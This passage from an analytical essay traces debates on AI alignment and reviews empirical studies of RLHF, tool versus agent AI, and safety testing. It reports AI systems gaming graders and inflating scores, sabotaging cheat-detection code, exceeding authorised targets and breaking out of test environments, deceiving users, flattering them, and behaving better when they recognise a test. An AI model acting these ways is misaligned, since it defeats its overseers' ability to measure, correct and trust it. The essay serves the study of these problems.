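2. The system shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The system adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the choices people have made so far.

The third process works like chess ratings, which turn the difference between two players' points into a chance of winning. It adds up the predicted reward over each clip to get two totals, *R*₁ and *R*₂. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂). This is 50 per cent if the totals are equal and about 73 per cent if the first is one point higher. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 73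 per cent to about 71. The system then adjusts the predicted rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

To save effort, the system trained several reward predictors and asked people to compare the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, although this made some tasks harder to learn. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the 700 in one set of robot experiments took less than an hour. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a good scoring rule.

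This is close to Hibbard's 2004 design, in which one process learns what people approve of and another learns to bring it about. It also has the weakness that Yudkowsky described. Christiano and colleagues found that people had to give feedback throughout training, because otherwise the agent exploited mistakes in the reward predictor. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of the work, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

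Companies then applied the method to language models. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had people rank a model's answers and trained it to produce answers they would rank highly. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had learned only from text. AI developers have since used human feedback to train most chatbots, often together with feedback from other AIs. Yudkowsky's thirty-year prediction was therefore wrong about whether people would work on the problem, though he could still say they haven't solved it.

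### What language models know about right and wrong

Language models learned everyday moral concepts before they could do most intellectual work. *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Dillion et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 situations with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the situations may have been in the model's training data. In a 2025 experiment by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas slightly higher than advice from the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist.

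This removed a difficulty that Hibbard had raised in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He wrote that learning human values requires powerful AI, but that powerful AI must already have those values to be ethical. He also suggested that statistical methods might learn values from examples better than people could write them down as rules, as had happened with translation. Language models confirmed this, and learned a great deal about human values before they were powerful enough to threaten humanity. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that models have to understand honesty and helpfulness early because they learn from so much human writing, but adds that an AI can know what these words mean without being motivated by them.

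In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. He accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he argued that it had also expected people to have difficulty producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He thought GPT-4 could nearly do this, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and ask whether it was good. He did not claim that GPT-4 had solved the separate problem of getting an AI to care about the answer.

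Part of the dispute was about Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes a machine that grants wishes by resetting time until an outcome satisfies the wish. Someone wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the machine can grant this in ways that kill her. The machine also has a regret button and avoids outcomes in which anyone presses it, but a burning beam crushes the user before he can reach the button. Barnett thought the essay suggested that people would find it hard to specify what they want, and he thought GPT-4 had made this easier.

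In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's goals. One of his defenders added that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, but that nobody thinks this solves the problem. Other readers found the comparison unfair because a stranger knows little about the decision and answers slowly, whereas developers can build a language model into the AI itself.

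Barnett was right about the order of events. In the 2013 transcript, Yudkowsky said he expected commercial AIs to "stay well below human levels of abstraction" until a sudden jump. Another defender of MIRI conceded in 2023 that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language well so early. This skill with language makes it easier to tell an AI what people want, and nobody has to write out human values by hand. But Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding human values and caring about them still holds, because a model's answers about ethics do not show what it will do when it can gain something by acting differently. He also considered the success of deep learning bad news overall, because people understand so little of what happens inside such networks.

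### Cheating and flattery

In reward hacking, an AI earns a high score in a way its trainers did not want. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model did this in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead found and returned the correct answer that the grading program had already computed. On a broader set of tasks, METR found reward hacking in less than 1 per cent of attempts. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time. Hibbard and Loosemore had expected a capable AI to avoid this kind of mistake, but o3 made it without misunderstanding what the user wanted.

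The behaviour continued in 2026. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July knew the attack was outside their task, and in Epoch AI's test of invention, models repeated training runs to inflate their scores even though they recognised this was misleading. These cases differ from the smiling faces because the models were pursuing scores in narrow tests, and nobody has shown that they wanted high scores in general. But they show that a system can understand an instruction and knowingly break it.

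Flattery is a more direct result of training on approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2013 that the category "what humans agree with" would include ways of fooling them, and users had rewarded that category through their ratings.

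Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven leading models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People who received flattering answers became less willing to repair their conflicts but rated those answers more highly. Training a model on such ratings would make the problem worse. However, OpenAI noticed the fault and quickly reversed the update, a correction that Yudkowsky's AI would not have allowed.

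### How far trained values carry over

Yudkowsky's example with fifteen pictures was about which rule an AI learns when several fit its training. Betley and colleagues tested something similar in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or power. The trained model still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The original model did not do this. In a version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached 50 per cent for some models.

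The same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, and not only how to write it. This supports Steinhardt's view that AIs form broad moral concepts, and shows that training can connect those concepts to behaviour. It also means a small mistake in training can have much wider effects than the designers intended. Betley and colleagues chose the questions partly because they brought out the effect, so the percentages do not measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

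Anthropic found a similar effect without deliberately training a model on harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other situations. In 12 per cent of trials it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations but left much of the bad behaviour in tasks where it acted on its own. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

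Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, studied older Claude models that misbehaved in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. When the researchers trained a model directly on situations like those in the test, its score improved but it did no better in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced its misbehaviour in the test almost to zero, even though in the test the model faced the dilemmas itself. Stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

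These results are the best evidence for Hibbard's and Goertzel's hope that a machine can learn values and apply them in new situations. But they come from one company's tests of its own older models, and we can't tell from a low misbehaviour score why a model behaves well. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers have found that the effects of training sometimes spread too widely and sometimes hardly at all, and they cannot yet reliably predict which will happen.

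## Could a powerful AI be a tool that only gives answers?

If nobody can reliably predict which values an AI will learn, it might be safer to build one that answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers. In 2012, Karnofsky argued that the Singularity Institute had overlooked this safer design. This was his second objection to the institute, after his claim that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would probably cause a disaster.

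### Karnofsky's example of Google Maps

Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because neither the calculation nor the display is an instruction to change the world.

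Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate calculating a result from acting on it. IBM's Watson gave its own answers when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have shown a person its best candidates with a score for each. Nearly all existing software could run this way, so Karnofsky thought the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". His tool had no goals to restrain, unlike the "oracle" AIs the institute had discussed, which it usually imagined as agents with their own goals that people would confine and question.

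He also expected a tool to help with the safety problem. Researchers could test a utility function before giving it to any agent by asking the tool what an agent with that function would do. The tool might make all earlier work on friendliness unnecessary.

Some people objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that it could work from a fixed set of data and recommend what to collect next. People could later drop their checks one at a time, as experience in each field showed that a step worked as intended.

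### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied later that year. He accepted that a planning system that does not modify itself might be the best design, and that it would avoid the problem of keeping goals stable through many rewrites. But he thought most of the other problems would remain, and that the same specialists would have to solve them.

Karnofsky had described his tool as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts the result of each and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can check every action, even in a toy problem. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing new algorithms. A tool that could beat people at such work would have to do original computer science and write its own code. The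 plan it found would depend on how it searched as well as how it scored the results.

Displaying an answer in a form users can understand is also harder than it looks. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check by hand that the protein will fold as predicted. Users must then either trust the tool or ask its designers to reward it for making them understand. But a tool rewarded this way chooses its words for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will soon die of it whatever he does. He believes this and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

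This is a good objection to a tool that chooses its reports by predicting how people will react to them. Google Maps doesn't do that, and neither did the tool Karnofsky sketched, which scored the recommended action and left the report to a separate display program. Yudkowsky doubted that a simple display would be enough for plans too complicated for people to follow. The question is still open because nobody has had to explain such plans across every subject.

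Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software works as a tool. A computer moves data around in its memory, and a car's stability control brakes the wheels, without needing anyone's approval. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they look at.

### The pressure to let tools act

In their 2011 emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn had already discussed how easily someone could turn a tool into an agent. Tallinn imagined a short "master" program that queries the tool for the next step toward some goal, carries it out, and repeats. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program would probably be simple to write, but he thought that letting Google Maps drive one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Driverless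 taxis have since shown that many reasonable people are willing to let software drive them. Karnofsky worried more about a person who used the tool to design weapons and seize power.

Tallinn also predicted that competing groups would try to reduce the time their AIs spent waiting for humans. Karnofsky agreed, but he didn't think it mattered much, because he expected the first reckless group with such a tool to win immediately.

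In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky considered the argument that a race for power would lead people to build agents instead of tools. He replied that a theory of friendliness would not help in that case. A programmer who launches an AGI in the hope of gaining power is already ignoring the usual advice to be careful and test first, and would ignore the theory too, because applying it would slow the project down just as much. Karnofsky thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

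*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argued that it would not take a reckless programmer to turn tools into agents, because ordinary customers would rather have a task done for them than be told how to do it. A person who must approve each step also becomes more of a bottleneck as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If a better AI needs only 5 minutes, checking goes from a sixth of the total time to two-thirds.

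The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

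Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent as well as more useful. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a question. It can also choose only to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern acknowledged that this holds only if the agent has learned when acting does not help. The argument also concerns only ability, and the freedom to act makes an agent more dangerous. *Tools want to become agents*, published on *LessWrong*, made a related argument. A tool that looks for the best plan within its owner's resources may find that it is the most effective of those resources, and recommend that the owner let it act.

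Gwern expected laws and the fear of rare disasters to slow the shift from tools to agents but not to remove the pressure for it. This argument is stronger than the one Karnofsky had answered because it does not depend on anyone being greedy or careless.

### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the most detailed alternative to a single all-purpose agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) called it "comprehensive AI services". Separate AI services would translate, design spacecraft, prove theorems and do thousands of other tasks, including developing new services. AI could then speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself. Some services would be agents, but each would have a limited task.

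In his design for an engineering service, one part discusses the customer's wishes, another turns them into a technical specification, and others generate, simulate and score designs. Separate systems can look for faults in each proposal. Developers can test each part by itself, which is difficult with a single agent that does everything internally.

Drexler also dealt with advice that manipulates people. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if a client follows it. An honest description persuades 30 per cent of clients, and an alarming one persuades 90 per cent. An adviser that scores descriptions by their results expects 3 points from the honest one and 9 from the alarming one, so it favours the alarming one. If it instead counts the value of the plan *given that the client accepts it*, both descriptions score 10, and manipulating the client doesn't raise the score.

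This removes one motive for deception that Yudkowsky had worried about, though the adviser may still misjudge how good the plan is. Drexler also warned that developers competing for users may produce systems that give appealing but harmful advice. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was a mild case, since users had rewarded flattery. It shows that a system that only answers questions can mislead people without planning to.

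On competition, Drexler separated fast decisions from slow ones. A missile defence system or a trading program has to act before a person could decide. But a government choosing a long-term strategy has time to think, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer a list of excellent options. He therefore expected senior leaders to keep their authority. This is a reasonable answer to Gwern where decisions are few and important, but it doesn't cover work such as programming, where thousands of small decisions can together have large effects.

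Drexler argued that a general-purpose agent would add little to what services already provided. He still thought people would probably build one "unless actively prevented", because so many wanted to, and he saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. By 2023 he thought language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, because one model could do many of the jobs he had assigned to separate systems.

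### Bengio's Scientist AI

By 2025 the leading companies were openly trying to build agents, and supporters of tool AI no longer described it as the default. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" as a deliberate alternative to agents. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Developers would train it to explain the world, not to imitate people, please them or pursue goals.

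Even a forecast can change what it predicts, as when a prediction about an election affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. The system then cannot make a forecast come true by choosing what to say. They also want a training method with a single best solution, so that more computing power brings the system closer to the correct probabilities. This guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite computing power, so a real system could still be wrong.

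They foresee three uses: helping scientists, helping researchers to build more intelligent AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. This partly avoids Gwern's objection, because customers can keep their agents and an automatic check is much faster than a human one. But small risks add up, so the limit would have to apply to whole tasks. If the guardrail allows any single action with less than one chance in 1,000 of serious harm, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions just below that limit has about a 63 per cent chance of causing serious harm at least once.

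Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on the answer and telling it what happened, which is the same loop as Tallinn's master program. They rely on security and law to prevent this. They also say that competition between companies and between countries selects for AIs that act more independently, and that only global coordination can stop it. They hope coordination will be easier if countries can get many of AI's benefits without building agents.

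### How the prediction turned out

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Ben West's *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked who had been right. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI was more general than Karnofsky's side had expected, but it was also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised the commenter. Another thought the field was already heading towards agents, and promised to admit a serious mistake if, five years later, the best systems still could not take long series of actions without people and nobody had coordinated to prevent it. On the *LessWrong* version of the question, one reader gave Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning.

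Karnofsky's claim that tools were possible has held up well. The first version of ChatGPT answered questions on almost any subject and did nothing between them. But ChatGPT did not settle his dispute with Yudkowsky about superhuman planners, because it produced the kind of text it had learned from people's writing and ratings, rather than searching for the plan with the greatest effect.

He was less right about how such a system would work. He expected programmers to write the calculation as a separate step that users could inspect, and in his emails to Tallinn he doubted that an AGI could learn its abilities by trial and error. But nobody wrote the planning step in a language model, and people can read only a little of what happens inside one. Developers can still separate the model's text from the program that acts on it. That program can be very short, since it only has to run the model's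 text as commands on a computer, return the results to the model and prompt it for the next step. Programmers connected GPT-3 to a command line this way within weeks of its release in 2020.

The forecast that people would keep to tools was wrong. By 2026 companies were selling their leading models as agents that work alone for long periods, which settled the commenter's five-year test early. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that laboratories build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. But the testers had already given o1 a task and the means to carry it out, so the example shows that agents may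 exceed their limits, not that a question-answering system becomes an agent by itself.

Engineers at the leading laboratories have handed first coding and then checking to AI. This resembles Karnofsky's proposal to gradually remove human review from data collection, except that competition sets much of the pace.

In his argument about the race for power, he assumed that anyone who launched an agent would be too reckless to use safety research. But large companies built the agents, and they readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products, such as training on human feedback. They would have been much less likely to wait years for a complete theory of friendliness, so his conclusion about that theory has held up better than his reason for it.

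He was also right that AI would help with safety research, though that AI is often an agent, as it was in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has yet built the tool he imagined, one whose reasoning researchers could inspect and whose advice would make earlier work on friendliness unnecessary.

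## Can safety be learned by experiments on weaker systems?

People who build AI agents need to find out how each one will behave before it can do serious harm. Several early critics thought developers should build weak systems, watch what they do and correct the faults, as engineers do with other technologies. Yudkowsky replied that good behaviour in a weak AI may be very little evidence of how the same design would behave once it is far more powerful.

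### Goertzel's programme

Goertzel set out the experimental approach in his 2010 IEET essay. Developers would first build early AGIs with modest roles, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study the ethics of these systems as well as their intelligence, and try to turn the results into a solid theory. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing because of the risks, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies.

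Goertzel thought most AI researchers already assumed that safety could be learned in roughly this way, by experimenting on weaker systems. The institute's supporters rejected this because they thought an early AGI might improve itself beyond human control while people were still studying it. Goertzel answered that a hard takeoff was very unlikely until an AI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and that AIs would approach that level fairly gradually. He worried more about malicious people getting hold of early AGIs. He also saw harm in delay, since people were dying of diseases that an AGI might help cure.

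In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel said the essay still gave his basic opinion. His own system, OpenCog, was about half programmed by then, and he still planned to teach the finished program much as parents teach a child. He also complained that one of the institute's staff had promised him, but not produced, a rigorous argument that an AGI built without a theory of friendliness would almost certainly kill everyone.

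OpenCog did not become an AGI, so Goertzel never ran his experiments on it. The companies that build language models have since carried out his first two steps with a very different kind of system. They have not completed the third, because no theory yet predicts from a model's training how it will behave in a new situation. Humanity has not jointly decided whether to continue, and each company decides for itself after testing its latest model.

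### Yudkowsky's barrel

Everyone at the October 2013 meeting agreed that a general AI would be much harder to predict than a Mars rover. Amodei described the choice between proof and experiment as one between trying harder to get formal guarantees and giving up on them to think in statistical terms. Steinhardt preferred statistical methods. According to MIRI's summary, he thought they could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to work for anything as complicated as a human-level AI.

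Yudkowsky replied that he trusted statistical guarantees "to do what the guarantee actually says". After 1,000 independent draws of good balls from a barrel whose contents never change, he would fully trust the next ball to have less than one chance in 1,000 of being bad. A rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace gives nearly the same answer. If every failure rate seems equally likely at the start, the chance of a bad draw after *n* good ones is 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 1,002 here.

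The calculation does not apply to a different barrel, and someone who tests an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then switches it on in the real world has changed barrels. Yudkowsky called this problem "context change". According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he worried about it as well as about errors in self-modification. Great intelligence would change many conditions that nobody could vary in the tests, such as which actions the AI can take. In his example, an AI made people happy only until it could produce smiles directly.

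An AI's behaviour can change as it becomes more powerful, even if its goal stays the same. Suppose an AI always takes the action that ranks highest under its goal, and one in every 100,000 possible actions is a disaster that ranks above every safe action. A weak version that can choose among 1,000 actions has about a 1 per cent chance of having a disastrous one available, so its builders will probably see only good behaviour, however often they test it. A powerful version that can choose among a million actions will almost certainly have at least one available, and will take it.

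Steinhardt objected that conditions change constantly, long before an AI becomes superintelligent, and that an AI that broke whenever they changed would not even reach human level. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would first make some disabling mistake about the world, so safety might correlate with working at all. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can work without being safe, even though it can't be safe unless it works. His argument was stronger, because an AI that copes well with new conditions may use that skill to pursue a goal nobody wanted.

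He conceded that small and large changes of context are similar problems at a deep enough level, "which is why there's any hope whatsoever". He also thought the main difficulty was what the programmers could see. If they can watch only an AI's behaviour and not its internal workings, more can go wrong without their noticing. That is a reason to study the internal workings of weak systems, which is also a kind of experiment.

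### Steinhardt's alternative

In his February 2014 essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt argued, among other things, that useful statistical guarantees do not require data drawn from a fixed distribution. His example was a gambler who sees other people's bets on each horse race before placing his own. In the long run, the gambler can do almost as well as the best of them, even if there are a billion of them and he does not know at first whom to trust.

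The gambler starts by giving all the other gamblers equal weight. In each race he bets the weighted average of their bets, then reduces each gambler's weight according to how much they lost. If nobody can lose more than one unit per race, then after *T* races with *N* other gamblers he has lost at most √(½*T* ln *N*) units more than the best of them. For a billion gamblers and 10,000 races, this is about 322 units, or 0.03 units per race. The guarantee holds however the races change, even if an enemy fixes them.

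This does answer the claim that statistics works only when conditions stay the same. But the guarantee covers only the average result over many races, and it assumes that no single loss can be very large. It offers little protection to a gambler who could lose everything in one race. If all billion advisers go wrong when conditions change, he will too, because he relies on their advice.

In a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt also proposed that researchers work their way up a sliding scale from the systems of 2014 to those of a few decades later, instead of reasoning about AGI in the abstract. He thought turning one very hard problem into a series of increasingly hard ones was a much better way to make progress. He admitted that the easy problems might need entirely different work from the hard ones.

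Muehlhauser expected this to happen often. Engineers can test a self-driving car, turn it off, adjust it and test it again, but he thought nobody could do that with a strongly self-improving AGI. Steinhardt still thought the easier problems were the best place to start. He was not convinced that anyone had to prove AI systems safe, though he wanted more work on formal specifications and on tools for understanding what a system had learned. He thought researchers could choose their problems without knowing when AGI would come, unless perhaps it was only ten years away, which he considered very unlikely.

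In a June 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Jacob Steinhardt told other AI researchers that some technical problems in present systems would also matter for far more capable ones.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano, Chris Olah and two colleagues published a paper that turned this approach into a list of research problems. Most of them worked at Google or OpenAI or had close ties to them. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system, and illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

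- **Avoiding side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess or switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** The owner cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from limited feedback that it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone.
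- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Robustness to distributional shift.** The robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

The last of these is what Yudkowsky called context change, described in machine learning terms. Researchers could already study it in small systems. For example, a program trained to recognise clear speech makes many mistakes when there is background noise, often with high confidence. The paper's proposals include getting systems to detect unfamiliar conditions so that they can ask for help or act more cautiously.

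Amodei and his co-authors thought people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence. This made the subject accessible to researchers who did not share Yudkowsky's premises, but the five problems omit the case of an AI that recognises it is being tested and behaves better because of it.

### Three methods in use

Safety training adjusts a model until it behaves as its developer wants. Besides using human feedback, developers now train models against automated attackers. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released on 3 September, describes how OpenAI used one AI to attack another and trained the second to resist. The share of these hidden attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent,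 so failures fell about eighteenfold. The model also did well against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of the training. This shows that the training carries over to new attacks, but not that it would carry over to a much more capable model.

Behavioural tests give a model a chance to do something wrong and measure how often it does. Some are "honeypots", which tempt the model to misbehave. OpenAI built one after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The model gets a difficult or impossible task and could get further by going beyond the target it has permission to attack. Other tests imitate ordinary work. In one, OpenAI used more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent, and counted how often the model did something seriously wrong. Developers can run such tests on each new version and compare the results.

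Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, where each piece of text produces a long list of numbers. They can average these numbers over many texts of one kind, do the same for another kind, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction that tends to separate the two. They can then measure new text along that direction, or remove it while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that used a similar method to find signs inside an open model that it recognised tests, and several others in which changing such signals altered behaviour relevant to safety. In 2013 Steinhardt and Amodei thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI, but Yudkowsky was closer to the truth in expecting such systems to be opaque at first and only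 partly transparent later.

### Faults found before release

The tests of GPT-6 Astra gave encouraging results. In the simulation of ordinary coding work, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the released product's safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also began to require that models pass alignment tests before most of its own staff could use them.

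A model that fails one time in 100 could still get through 300 runs without a failure, so a score of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. OpenAI also designed this test after a known accident, so the result mainly shows that the same accident is less likely to happen again. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", the same point Yudkowsky had made with his barrel example.

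On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it did worse than the previous version on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

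This is the clearest case so far of experiments doing what Goertzel and Steinhardt hoped. OpenAI found a fault in a model that could not yet do catastrophic harm, and gave up a product launch because of it. The episode also shows that safety gains do not automatically carry over from one version to the next. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model less than four weeks earlier, and staying within authorised limits was one of that model's strengths.

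A change of context weakens good test results as evidence much more than bad ones. Deception in a test shows developers that the model can deceive people, but good behaviour shows them only how it behaves in tests. Bad results can still mislead. Li and colleagues point out that a model might misbehave in a simulation because it realises that nothing there has real consequences.

### Models that recognise tests

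Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell a test from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers used a fifth of the records to choose the most revealing set of questions for each model, because different models respond best to different questions.

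They then calculated how often a model would give a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main American developers did better than that developer's earlier ones. Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

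Some of this success may come from superficial clues. Chats, as opposed to coding sessions, were more common among the tests than among the real records, but a model that called every chat a test would score only about 0.60. The source of the real records also mattered, because every model judged records written by Anthropic's Claude models to be more like real use. The identity of the writer accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and Li and colleagues applied a correction for this. The exact ranking of models is therefore uncertain, but all twelve can clearly recognise many tests.

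A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and neither proves that the model changes its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason unprompted about being in a test in up to a third of runs on some tests. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it.

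OpenAI similarly distinguishes "metagaming" from "oversight gaming". Metagaming is a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In oversight gaming, the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to measure. Only oversight gaming makes a result wrong, but it is harder for developers to detect.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tempting situations that it believes are real, and never in those it takes for tests. It recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real situations for tests. Its developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent, but the rate in use will be 8 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 per cent while the rate in use stays at 8 per cent. The developers may then wrongly believe that they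 have made the model four times safer.

This is a mild form of the context change that Yudkowsky feared. The model moves from one barrel to another, as in his original example, but it can also tell the difference, which is worse. However, it does not become vastly more powerful in the process, and its developers can study the problem and try again. They can build tests out of real tasks, as OpenAI did with its coding simulation, or suppress the model's internal signs of recognizing a test and see whether it behaves worse.

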